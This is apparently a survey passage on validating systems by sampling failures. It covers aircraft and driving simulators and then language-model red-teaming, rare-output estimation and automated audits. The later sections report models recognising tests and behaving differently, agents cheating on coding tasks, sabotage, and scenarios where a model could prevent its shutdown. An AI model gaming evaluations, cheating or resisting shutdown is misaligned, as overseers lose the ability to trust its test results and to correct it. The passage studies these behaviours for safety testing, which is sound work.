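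## Sampling failures in proportion to how likely they are

Geometric diversity, clusters and filled grid cells don't account for how often a system would encounter each failure. A limit on distance accounts for likelihood only crudely, because it admits everything within the limit and excludes everything beyond it. A tester who can assign a probability to each input can instead draw failures at random in proportion to their probability. Likely failures then come up more often, but unlikely ones can still appear.

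Researchers mostly use this approach on simulated cars, aircraft and robots, because nobody can write down the probability of a photograph. In a simulator, the tester varies a manageable number of disturbances, such as sensor errors, gusts of wind and the actions of other drivers, and assumes a probability for each.

### The failure distribution

Let $x$ be the full sequence of disturbances in one simulated run, $p(x)$ its probability density under the tester's assumptions, and $F$ the set of sequences that make the system fail. The failure distribution is

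$$p^\star(x) = \begin{cases} p(x)/P(F) & \text{if } x \in F \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\text{with}\qquad P(F) = \int_F p(x)\,dx$$

Here $P(F)$ is the probability that a random run fails, and dividing by it makes the probabilities of all the failures add up to one.

The simplest way to sample from this distribution is to run random simulations and keep the failures. This gives exact samples, but if the system fails once in a million runs, each sample takes a million simulations on average. Most testers therefore use some kind of search, often an optimiser that looks for the input with the highest score.

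In the brightness example, an optimiser searching for the most probable failure will return a brightness just above 2, where the density is about 62 times the density just below $-3.5$. Running it again gives the same answer. An optimiser searching for the most extreme failure will keep raising the brightness. Neither objective favours failures from region B. A sampler can return them because it draws failures from each region in proportion to that region's share of the failure distribution, which is 99% for A and 1% for B.

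That share is still small enough that a set of 100 perfect samples misses B about 36% of the time ($0.99^{100}$), and a tester needs about 295 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it. Sampling only failures avoids the runs in which nothing goes wrong, but it does not make a rare failure more common among failures.

### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a search for the single most likely failure. If $s_t$ is the state of the simulator at time $t$ and $x_t$ the disturbance at that time, the search tries to

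$$\text{maximise } \prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in a failure}$$

The search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward. At each step before the end, the reward is $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$, and adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. A run that ends in failure earns a fixed bonus. Any other run loses points according to how far it was from failing, which guides the search before it has found any failure. The bonus has to be large, or a probable near miss could score higher than an improbable collision.

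The researchers tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They had only the compiled program and could not see its internal state, so they searched over the seeds of the simulator's random number generator and replayed the same seeds to return to an earlier point in a run. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

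The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none. The encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near collision, and the search made 2,000 attempts at each, so the 18% is not a failure rate. In several failures, the two crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilots took to respond to a warning, so an instruction to climb brought the aircraft closer together.

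With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three followed the same instruction, gaining no vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, which is good evidence that the search can find real weaknesses.

The search returned only the best run for each encounter, so the variety came mainly from the 100 starting positions. The researchers grouped the results by hand. In a later experiment, they kept the ten best runs from each of 2,700 encounters, looking for cases where ACAS X failed and TCAS, the system it was to replace, did not. They found 28 near collisions from only ten encounters. When they searched for cases where TCAS failed and ACAS X did not, they found 39 from 22 encounters. This agrees with larger random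 simulations in which ACAS X was safer overall.

The most likely failure can also look unlike a typical one. It keeps every disturbance as close to its most probable value as possible, except for the few changes needed to cause the failure, whereas a real run has hundreds of small disturbances at once. The same difference between high density and high probability explains why pictures of a single flat colour scored so well under a density model.

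### Moving through the failures with Markov chains

At each step, a Markov chain sampler proposes a change to the current disturbance and accepts or rejects it, so that in the long run it spends time in each region of the disturbance space in proportion to that region's probability. The acceptance rule needs only the ratio of two densities, so the unknown $P(F)$ cancels out.

Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a version that follows the gradient of the density and can take much longer steps. The failure distribution has no useful gradient among safe runs, because its density is zero there. They therefore soften its edge. If $\Delta$ is a run's distance from failing, the sampler uses

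$$\log p(x) + \log \mathcal{N}(\Delta \mid 0, \epsilon)$$

where the second term is the log density of a normal distribution with a small variance $\epsilon$. Safe runs become less probable the further they are from failing, and all failures have $\Delta = 0$.

In tests on an inverted pendulum, 98% of the runs sampled by the method failed, compared with 0.3% for random simulation. The figures were 78% and 0.05% for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, and 16% and 0.003% for a lunar lander. In the crossing test, random simulation and an older Markov chain method found only collisions caused by sensor errors. The new method also found collisions in which the pedestrian moved unexpectedly, including extreme cases in which the car had stopped and the pedestrian walked into it.

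A chain that starts in one failure region may never cross the safe runs between it and another. The researchers therefore ran 10 to 30 chains from different starting points. This helps find more varied failures but makes the samples less proportional to how likely each failure is. If five chains start in A and five in B, and none crosses over, the results will be split evenly between A and B, although the true split is 99 to 1.

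Something like this seems to have happened with the pendulum. Falls in one direction had an average log density of $-17.4$, and falls in the other had $-28.1$. All the sampled failures together averaged $-24.7$, which implies that about two-thirds of them were in the direction with the lower density. The failures from random simulation, which are exact draws, averaged $-18.4$. The Markov chains found both kinds of fall, but how often each kind appeared is not a reliable guide to their relative probabilities.

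### RADIUM's softened target

Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, soften the boundary in a different way, by sampling from

$$p_{\text{failure}}(\phi;\theta) \propto p_{\phi,0}(\phi)\,e^{-[J^*-J(\theta,\phi)]_+}$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the uncertain features of the environment, such as the wind or the positions of obstacles, and $p_{\phi,0}(\phi)$ is their prior density, before conditioning on failure. The system's adjustable parameters are $\theta$. The cost $J(\theta,\phi)$ measures how badly a run went, and a run counts as a failure when its cost reaches $J^*$. The bracket $[u]_+$ equals $u$ when $u$ is positive and $e^u - 1$ otherwise.

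A run exactly at the failure threshold keeps all of its prior density. A run one unit short of the threshold keeps $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of its prior density, and a run five units short keeps 0.7%. For the worst failures, the density increases by a factor of up to about 2.7.

The units of cost therefore matter. In region A alone, with brightness as the cost, a threshold of 2 and no extra weight for severe failures, only about 11% of the samples would be failures, because safe runs are so much more numerous that together they hold most of the weight. Multiplying the cost and the threshold by ten raises this to about 77%, even though the ranking of the runs stays the same. A tester using this target has to choose the scale carefully.

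RADIUM begins by sampling from the prior and gradually strengthens the exponential term, which makes the search less likely to settle in one failure region too early. It also repairs the system by adjusting $\theta$, and after each round of adjustments it searches for failures again because the old ones may no longer occur.

*A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023) compared an earlier version of the method with two rival methods for repairing a drone formation and a power grid. The rivals appeared to have fixed every failure they had predicted, but the repaired systems still had a long tail of failures on 100,000 random tests. The sampling method's predictions matched the worst results on those tests much better than the rivals' did.

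### DiFS and its five test problems

In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) train a diffusion model to generate disturbances directly. Their method, DiFS, gives the model random noise and a number, called the robustness, that specifies how close the run should come to failing. For the lander, the robustness depends on the distance between the landing point and the edge of the pad.

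DiFS starts with random simulations, records the robustness of each and trains the model to generate disturbances with a given robustness. It then repeats four steps:

1. Ask the model for disturbances at robustness levels between the current threshold and failure.
2. Simulate them and record the robustness they actually produce.
3. Lower the threshold to a value that the lowest 30% or 50% of these runs reach.
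4. Retrain the model on all runs so far that came close enough to failing.

The loop ends when the threshold reaches the level that counts as failure, so the model can learn from near misses long before random simulation would have produced a failure.

The five test problems were a toy problem with 2 disturbance values, a car at an intersection with 96, a pendulum with 100, a lunar lander with 400 and an F-16's automatic ground-avoidance system with 1,200. To get a true sample for comparison, the researchers ran random simulations until they had 1,000 failures for each problem. The lander fails about once in 1.8 million runs, so its sample took 2 billion simulations, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. DiFS was limited to 100,000 simulations, in which random testing would most likely have found no lander failures.

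They scored the generated runs on density, coverage and failure rate. Density and coverage use a neighbourhood around each true failure that extends to its fifth-nearest true failure. Density is high when the generated runs fall where true failures are close together. Coverage is the share of true failures with at least one generated run in their neighbourhood. The failure rate is the share of generated runs that fail. The table gives the averages for the two largest problems. One baseline, the cross-entropy method, repeatedly fits a simple distribution, here a mixture of two normal distributions, to the runs closest to failure.

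| Problem | Method | Density | Coverage | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | DiFS | 0.65 | 0.88 | 67% |
| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 0.11 | 0.03 | 91% |
| Lunar lander | Cross-entropy | none found | none found | 0% |
| F-16 | DiFS | 0.89 | 0.98 | 69% |
| F-16 | Adaptive stress testing | 0.16 | 0.002 | 41% |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy | 0.74 | 0.34 | 42% |

On the lander, adaptive stress testing produced a failure nine times out of ten, but these failures resembled only 3% of the true ones. DiFS produced failures less often but covered 88% of the true ones. Lee and colleagues designed adaptive stress testing to find one likely failure, so its low coverage is expected, but the result shows why a generator shouldn't be judged by its failure rate. On the toy problem, DiFS covered 84% of the true failures, and 90% of its samples were failures.

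These results are strong evidence that DiFS can imitate a failure distribution with many dimensions, but weaker evidence that it finds rare failure modes. Besides the toy problem, whose two failure regions are equally likely by design, the researchers identified separate groups of disturbances only for the pendulum and the lander. A pendulum that can fall left or right is also much easier to cover than a system with one common failure and one rare one. In the brightness example, only about 10 of 1,000 true failures would come from B, so a generator that never produced B would lose about 0.01 in coverage.

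DiFS also uses the assumed probabilities only for its first batch of simulations. After that, the model is trained partly on its own output, and no later step corrects errors in how often each kind of failure appears. The comparison with true failures suggests that these errors stayed small on these problems. On a new system, the tester would not have 1,000 true failures to compare with, because DiFS is meant to avoid the work of collecting them.

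### Sampling rare failures more often and correcting for it

Importance sampling lets a tester look at rare inputs more often and still estimate the true failure rate. The tester draws $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from a proposal distribution $q$ instead of $p$ and gives each failure a weight that undoes the change:

$$\hat{P}(F) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[x_i \in F]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. If $q$ produces a certain kind of input 100 times as often as $p$ does, each failure on that kind of input counts as one hundredth of a failure. The estimate is right on average, provided that $q$ can produce every failure that $p$ can.

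Suppose the tester in the brightness example raises the standard deviation from 1 to 2. The tester can do this without knowing where the failures are. The standard errors in the table are percentages of the rate being estimated.

| | 10,000 ordinary tests | 10,000 tests with doubled spread |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in A | 228 | 1,587 |
| Expected failures in B | 2 | 401 |
| Standard error of A's estimated rate | 6.6% | 3.3% |
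| Standard error of B's estimated rate | 66% | 7% |

The tester now sees B hundreds of times and gets better estimates for both regions. A failure at a brightness of 2.5 has a weight of about 0.19, and one at $-3.7$ about 0.012. Without the weights, the tester would report that the system fails in 20% of cases, when the true figure is 2.3%. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* warns that a tester who deliberately oversamples risky scenarios cannot report the raw share of failures as the real rate.

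The estimate can also mislead if the proposal leaves out a failure region. Suppose the tester has found only A and draws from a normal distribution with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 1. The chance of seeing B at least once in 10,000 tests is about 1 in 100,000. The estimated failure rate is close to the truth because B adds little to it, but the tester will almost certainly not learn that B exists.

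Now suppose the system also fails everywhere below $-2$, which would double its true failure rate to 4.6%. The same 10,000 tests would have only about a 3% chance of including any of these extra failures. The tester would usually report 2.3%, with a standard error of 1.5% of that value and no sign of a problem. If one of the extra failures did appear, its weight would be over 3,000, and it alone would add at least 34 percentage points to the estimate.

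To guard against this, DNV recommends a "defensive mixture", which takes some of the tests from the targeted proposal and the rest from normal operating conditions. If half come from each, no weight can exceed 2. The 5,000 ordinary tests would include over 100 failures below $-2$, so the tester would be very unlikely to miss a second region of that size. The ordinary tests would still miss the original region B about 31% of the time.

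Widening the distribution also stops working when there are many disturbances. With 24 independent ones, doubling every standard deviation makes the weights so uneven that, by a common rule of thumb, 10,000 draws are worth less than one ordinary draw. Testers therefore use methods that learn where the failures are, such as the cross-entropy method. A generator like DiFS could also serve as a proposal, but the tester would need to calculate the density $q(x)$ of each generated sequence. Delecki and colleagues mention that diffusion models can potentially provide this density, but they do not use it to estimate a failure rate.

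### How far the probabilities can be trusted

All these methods take $p(x)$ as given, and errors in it distort the estimated probabilities of the rarest failures most. If the standard deviation of brightness is really 1.2 instead of 1, the probability of A roughly doubles, from 2.3% to 4.8%, while the probability of B rises almost eightfold, from 0.023% to 0.18%. A tester could easily make an error of this size, since extreme conditions have the fewest records. Dawson and Fan list the need for a known prior among the limitations of their method.

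The usual assumption that disturbances at different times are independent may matter even more. Both failure modes that DiFS found for the lander involved a nearly constant error in its observed position and orientation, which made it drift off course. If 200 sensor errors are independent, their average has about 7% of the standard deviation of a single error, so a large constant error is extremely unlikely. But a badly calibrated sensor could produce one on every flight. The failure modes are therefore worth knowing about, but the published probability of about 1 in 1.8 million runs could be far too low for a real lander.

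A model can also overestimate how likely a failure is. Some of the near collisions that Lee and colleagues found required a pilot to climb or descend sharply towards another aircraft at the last moment. ACAS X alerts pilots to nearby traffic well before it tells them to manoeuvre, but the simulator did not model the effect of these alerts. The researchers therefore judged such failures to be even rarer than their model predicted.

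Tests on hardware give some idea of how much the simulator matters. Dawson and colleagues tested a driving policy on a one-tenth-scale car before and after RADIUM repaired the policy. They drew the test conditions from the same prior in simulation and on hardware.

| Policy | Failures in 1,000 simulated runs | Failures in 20 hardware runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4% | 25% |
| Repaired | 0.6% | 5% |

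If the original policy's true failure rate on hardware were 4.4%, five or more failures in 20 runs would happen only about once in 700 experiments, so the simulator almost certainly understated the risk. The evidence that the repair helped on hardware is much weaker. The original policy failed five times and the repaired one failed once, but a gap that large would arise by chance almost a fifth of the time. The researchers also showed that a crash predicted in simulation happened on the real car, so the simulator may be more useful for finding failures than for estimating how often they occur. It cannot reveal causes that it does not model, and Dawson and colleagues give loose cables and lost data packets as examples.

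### Realism, variety and collisions in driving scenarios

Traffic scenario generation involves the same trade-off between realism and finding failures. According to *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026), rewarding only adversarial goals can make other cars behave unrealistically, while enforcing strict realism can make the test less effective. Researchers increasingly report several measures together to show when a gain on one comes with a loss on another.

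In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Wang, Schlichting and colleagues extended DiFS to an intersection where the cars' starting positions and speeds vary. A second car can arrive from any of four directions, and they trained a separate model for each direction to generate errors in the tested car's view of that second car. They measured realism by density and variety by coverage.

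| Direction of the other car | Failure rate, random simulation | Failure rate, diffusion model | Density | Coverage | Coverage, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.00015% | 21.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | none found |
| North | 0.076% | 0.48% | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| West | 0.0022% | 0.94% | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 0.0092% | 1.6% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.38 |

The model's gain over random simulation varied widely. For cars from the south, collecting a true sample of about 1,000 failures took 707 million simulations, and the model produced failures over 100,000 times as often. For cars from the north, it produced them only about six times as often. In the north case, the cross-entropy method had a higher failure rate (1.3%) than the model but about half its coverage, because it concentrated on a few kinds of collision. The model for cars from the west missed more than half of the true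 failures, although Wang and colleagues describe coverage as high in all four cases.

Wang and colleagues set the level of sensor noise so that random simulation would produce a reasonable number of failures. A failure with high density is therefore typical of a car with that much noise, but not necessarily of a real car.

Generators trained on recorded traffic can be judged for realism more directly, by comparing their scenarios with real recordings. The dataset in *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) includes about 500 real safety-critical recordings, none of which ends in a collision. A good generator should therefore produce few collisions, but so would one that produced only ordinary traffic. The researchers also compare the distribution of the shortest time to collision in generated scenarios with that in real recordings. This comparison could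 identify a generator that avoids danger altogether, although it uses only about 100 held-out real recordings.

*AutoWorld* (2026) reports that its generator caused the intended collision in 41.8% of cases, compared with 23.7% for an earlier generator, Nexus. To increase variety, the researchers selected scenarios with a determinantal point process, which favours sets of dissimilar items and uses the same kind of determinant as geometric diversity. The variance of the cars' relative speed at impact rose from 1.27 to 4.58, and the variance of the point of contact rose from 1.53 to 6.19. The realism score also improved. But variance, like average distance, does not show how many kinds of collision there are.

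*AnchorDrive* (2026) generates driving scenarios from a user's description in words of a conflict, such as a car braking suddenly in front of the tested one. Cars in its scenarios left the road at a rate of 0.02, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for two earlier generators. Staying on the road is a reasonable minimum for realism, but it does not make a scenario likely. For example, a driver who brakes hard on an empty motorway for no reason also stays on the road. To weigh that failure against others, a tester would still need to know how often drivers brake this way.

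## Finding failures of language models with realistic prompts

In a driving simulator, the tester can list the disturbances and assume a probability for each, but nobody has a comparable list of what people will type into a language model. A prompt may be a single question or a long conversation that includes documents, code and the results of earlier actions. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. It generates a reply by choosing one token after another, usually with some randomness, so the same prompt can get a harmless reply on one run and a harmful one on the next.

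Text has no agreed measure of distance either. A one-word change, such as adding "not", can reverse a question's meaning, and a paraphrase can preserve it even if every word changes. It is therefore risky to assume that an edited prompt keeps its label, so testers usually judge the reply directly. They often use another model as the oracle to decide whether the reply is harmful, dishonest or otherwise a failure.

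### Likelihood, human judgement and real conversations

A common measure of how natural a prompt looks is its perplexity under a language model. For a prompt of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\Big)^{-1/N}$$

If every token in a prompt has a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. Because perplexity is an average, a single bizarre token can have little effect on it. If one token in a 50-token prompt has a probability of one in a million and the rest have one in 20, the perplexity rises only to about 25. Repetition is also easy to predict, so a prompt that repeats one phrase many times may have a lower perplexity than a normal question, much as flat colours had the highest density under an image model.

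The score depends on which model computes it. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025), which describes a search for prompts that lead to toxic replies, uses a small model trained on English novels rather than a large language model, because the training data of large models mix languages, slang and program code. The small model probably gives poor scores to misspelled questions and pasted error messages, which are common in real use. The researchers also had people compare the fluency of prompts. People can tell whether a prompt makes sense, but they have little idea how many users would write it.

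Real conversations contain misspellings and error messages about as often as they occur in actual use. But they come only from people who used an earlier system and let someone record their conversations, and they leave out anything users have not yet thought to ask.

### Training a model to write the test prompts

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write questions for another. They tested a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and trained a classifier to detect offensive replies. They began by prompting the first model for a list of questions to ask someone. Of the 500,000 questions it wrote, 18,444 (3.7%) got replies that the classifier flagged as offensive. The classifier makes mistakes, and if it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless replies, about a quarter of those 18,444 would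 be false positives.

They then trained the question writer with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that got offensive replies. In the most aggressive version, over 40% of the questions got an offensive reply, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible", so the writer produced mostly variations on one kind of question that worked. Up to 19% of the questions from the trained writers were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the original ones, so the training also moved the tests away from polite conversation.

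Perez and colleagues had tried to prevent this collapse with a penalty for moving away from the writer's starting point. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If $p$ is the starting distribution over prompts, $q$ the trained one and $s(x)$ the reward for prompt $x$, training tries to

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[s(x)] - T\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

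where $T$ sets the strength of the penalty. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that the best possible $q$ is proportional to $p(x)\,e^{s(x)/T}$. Suppose two kinds of question are equally common at the start and earn rewards of 0.5 and 0.4. With $T = 0.1$, the better kind becomes 2.7 times as common as the other. With $T = 0.01$, it becomes about 22,000 times as common, and the other kind has practically disappeared. A stronger penalty keeps more variety but finds fewer failures. At the strongest setting that Perez and colleagues tried, the questions were about as varied and as difficult as those written by paid human testers.

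Later methods try to keep the variety while losing less reward. Some add a bonus for prompts that differ from earlier ones, as DeepJanus does for digits. Others train the writer to produce each prompt with probability proportional to its reward, so the two kinds of question above would make up 56% and 44% of the tests. Grid-filling search also works on text, with topics and styles as the axes. A novelty bonus can reward random characters, because they are unlike any earlier prompt. To counter this, a likelihood penalty lowers the score of prompts to which a language model assigns low probability.

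*ASTPrompter* (2024) treats the search as adaptive stress testing, the method that Lee and colleagues used on aircraft warnings. Its objective rewards sequences that end in unsafe text and are probable under the tested model. This rules out gibberish, but users may not write the text that the model is likely to write.

Another approach is to search for descriptions of prompts instead of individual prompts. Anthropic's *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (2026) looks for categories of user query that reliably lead a model to violate its intended character. Each category is already close to a failure mode, and a tester could count how many real conversations fall into it.

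### Estimating the probability of a rare output

None of these searches shows how often a failure would occur in use. Wu and Hilton estimated the probability that a model's most likely next token is a particular rare token, on inputs drawn from a fully specified distribution. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions, such as English words drawn at random by frequency. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and distribution. They then chose 256 rare tokens, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model, so few that plain random sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

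Two of the methods use importance sampling, following the model's gradients towards inputs that produce the rare token. A third method instead records the values inside the model just before the output for many ordinary inputs. It splits each record into a component along one chosen direction and a remainder, then pairs every component with every remainder, turning $n$ records into $n^2$ artificial ones. The method then counts how many of these would produce the token. This assumes that the component and the remainder are independent.

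Importance sampling gave the best estimates. Wu and Hilton scored a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$ by

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the score treats a missed danger as worse than a false alarm. It is infinite when the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester of a real system would not have.

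Searches for the rarest tokens often found no example and returned zero, so Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced the score with one that stays finite in such cases. They also proposed a method that passes through a series of thresholds inside the model. If a tenth of the cases at each threshold reach the next, six thresholds give a probability of one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method did better on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the pairing method could do better, because it tends to overestimate. A tester worried about a catastrophe may reasonably prefer that bias.

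All these results come from settings very different from a deployed chatbot. Wu and Hilton drew each token independently, so their inputs are mostly incoherent, and a developer worried about one particular token could filter it out. The lowest true probabilities are also uncertain, since 4.3 billion inputs would contain such a token only about four times. Wu and Hilton suggest that a separate generative model could supply more natural inputs.

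Replies to the same prompt also vary at random, which is a separate problem. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model would answer a given prompt harmfully. The method is again importance sampling, with replies drawn from an unsafe version of the model. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. 500 ordinary samples would have only about a 5% chance of including a reply that rare.

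### Forecasting a large deployment from a small test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such probabilities to predict what will happen when many more people use a model. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it leads to the unwanted behaviour. Even if 1,000 test queries produce no failures, some will have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the highest ones show how the risk grows with the number of queries.

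For each query with elicitation probability $p$, they compute the score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that the highest score among $n$ queries should rise roughly linearly with $\log n$. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger $n$. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the worst in 1,000 has 1%. Then $-\ln p$ has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of 4.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

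In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues studied requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results of large samples. The table compares their method's errors with those of a simpler method that fits a single curve to all the scores. The errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

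| Quantity forecast | Average error, Jones and colleagues' method | Average error, single curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, forecast from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the single curve.

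Most of these forecasts are for the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. Their forecasts of the highest probability had an average error of only 0.17. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, which are the standing instructions a developer gives a model. These forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average.

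The third row of the table matters even if no single query is dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is 63%. But the forecasts assume that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues did not test them when the distributions differ. A language model wrote all their queries, so the experiments show that the forecasting method can work over large increases in scale, but not that the test queries resemble real ones.

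### When a model can recognise a test

Realism also matters for language models because they may recognise a test and behave differently. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that this can make a model look better or worse than it would in real use. It may behave well because someone is checking, or badly because it has worked out that its actions have no real consequences.

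Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were tests. They report the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's series scored highest. Li and colleagues write that Needham and others found scores of up to 0.83 on 1,000 transcripts in 2025, and up to 0.95 when they looked only at agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools.

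These scores depend partly on how researchers measure them. Some models recognised tests much better when Li and colleagues chose the wording of the question separately for each model. Which model had written the replies in a real conversation accounted for 11% of the variation in scores, and all the models tended to classify conversations with Claude as real use. The test transcripts also included many short questions with definite answers, while much of the real use was coding, so a model could score well by noticing the format.

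Format seems to explain much of how models recognize tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts from six groups of standard tests. It identified 98.9% to 100% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning often mentioned exam-style questions or requests for a file with a typical test name. Many of the real conversations it misjudged came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

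A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. In 27% of tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, compared with 0.02% of real conversations. The true rate of suspicion could be higher, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

### Making simulated audits more realistic

Many developers now test agents with automated audits. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, an auditor model receives a short description of the behaviour to look for, invents a situation, and plays both the user and the computer system the tested model works on. Another model judges the transcript. The files and messages the auditor invents often look artificial.

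Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured the realism of audits with a "realism win rate" in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. A judge model sees one audit and one real transcript and tries to pick the real one. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it wrongly picks the audit, so 50% would mean that it cannot tell them apart. In audits designed to tempt a coding agent into cheating on a task, the win rate was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the auditor could copy real system prompts, tool descriptions and code.

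Real materials helped much less when the situation was suspicious. In a scenario where the tested model learned that it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent it, the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the brief raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to the new brief raised it only to 19.3%. When Kissane and colleagues compared real conversations with each other, the judge tended to mistake the harmful ones for tests. A tester who keeps only scenarios with a high win rate would therefore discard some of the situations in which failures matter most.

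In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used more compute on each of the auditor's messages. The auditor drafts four versions, a copy of the tested model criticises each one twice, and the copy then chooses the version that looks most like real use. The table shows the results for 149 briefs.

| Tested model | Win rate, standard audit | Win rate, refined audit | Concerning behaviour in refined audits |
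|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

A copy of the tested model both chose the messages and judged the finished audits, so some improvement was almost certain. More convincingly, two other models detected less suspicion in the tested models' outputs. The refined audits were still easy to recognise, especially for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

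Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran the tested models inside real coding programs, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, so that the instructions and tools were genuine. On coding briefs, this raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21% and GPT-5.5's from 0.1% to 3%. Combining the real programs with the refined messages gave the highest win rate for every model. The gains for the other three models were not statistically significant.

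### What realism costs in failures found

The evidence is mixed on whether more realistic tests change how often models misbehave. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated when the audits became more realistic, although with 50 audits per setting they could have missed a moderate one. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe an earlier study, Gram, in which measured sabotage by Gemini agents fell to nearly zero. That study made the environment more realistic but also gave the agents fewer nudges to misbehave, so realism alone may not explain the drop.

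Ahlqvist and colleagues measured this tradeoff most directly by using a similar amount of computing to run a longer standard audit, in which the auditor could take 235 turns instead of 30 and try several lines of conversation. On all three models they compared, the worst behaviour it found was more concerning than the behaviour in the refined audits, but the transcripts were much less realistic. The longer audit is a better use of computing for a tester who only wants a list of bad behaviours to examine. The refined audit gives better evidence about how the model would behave in use.

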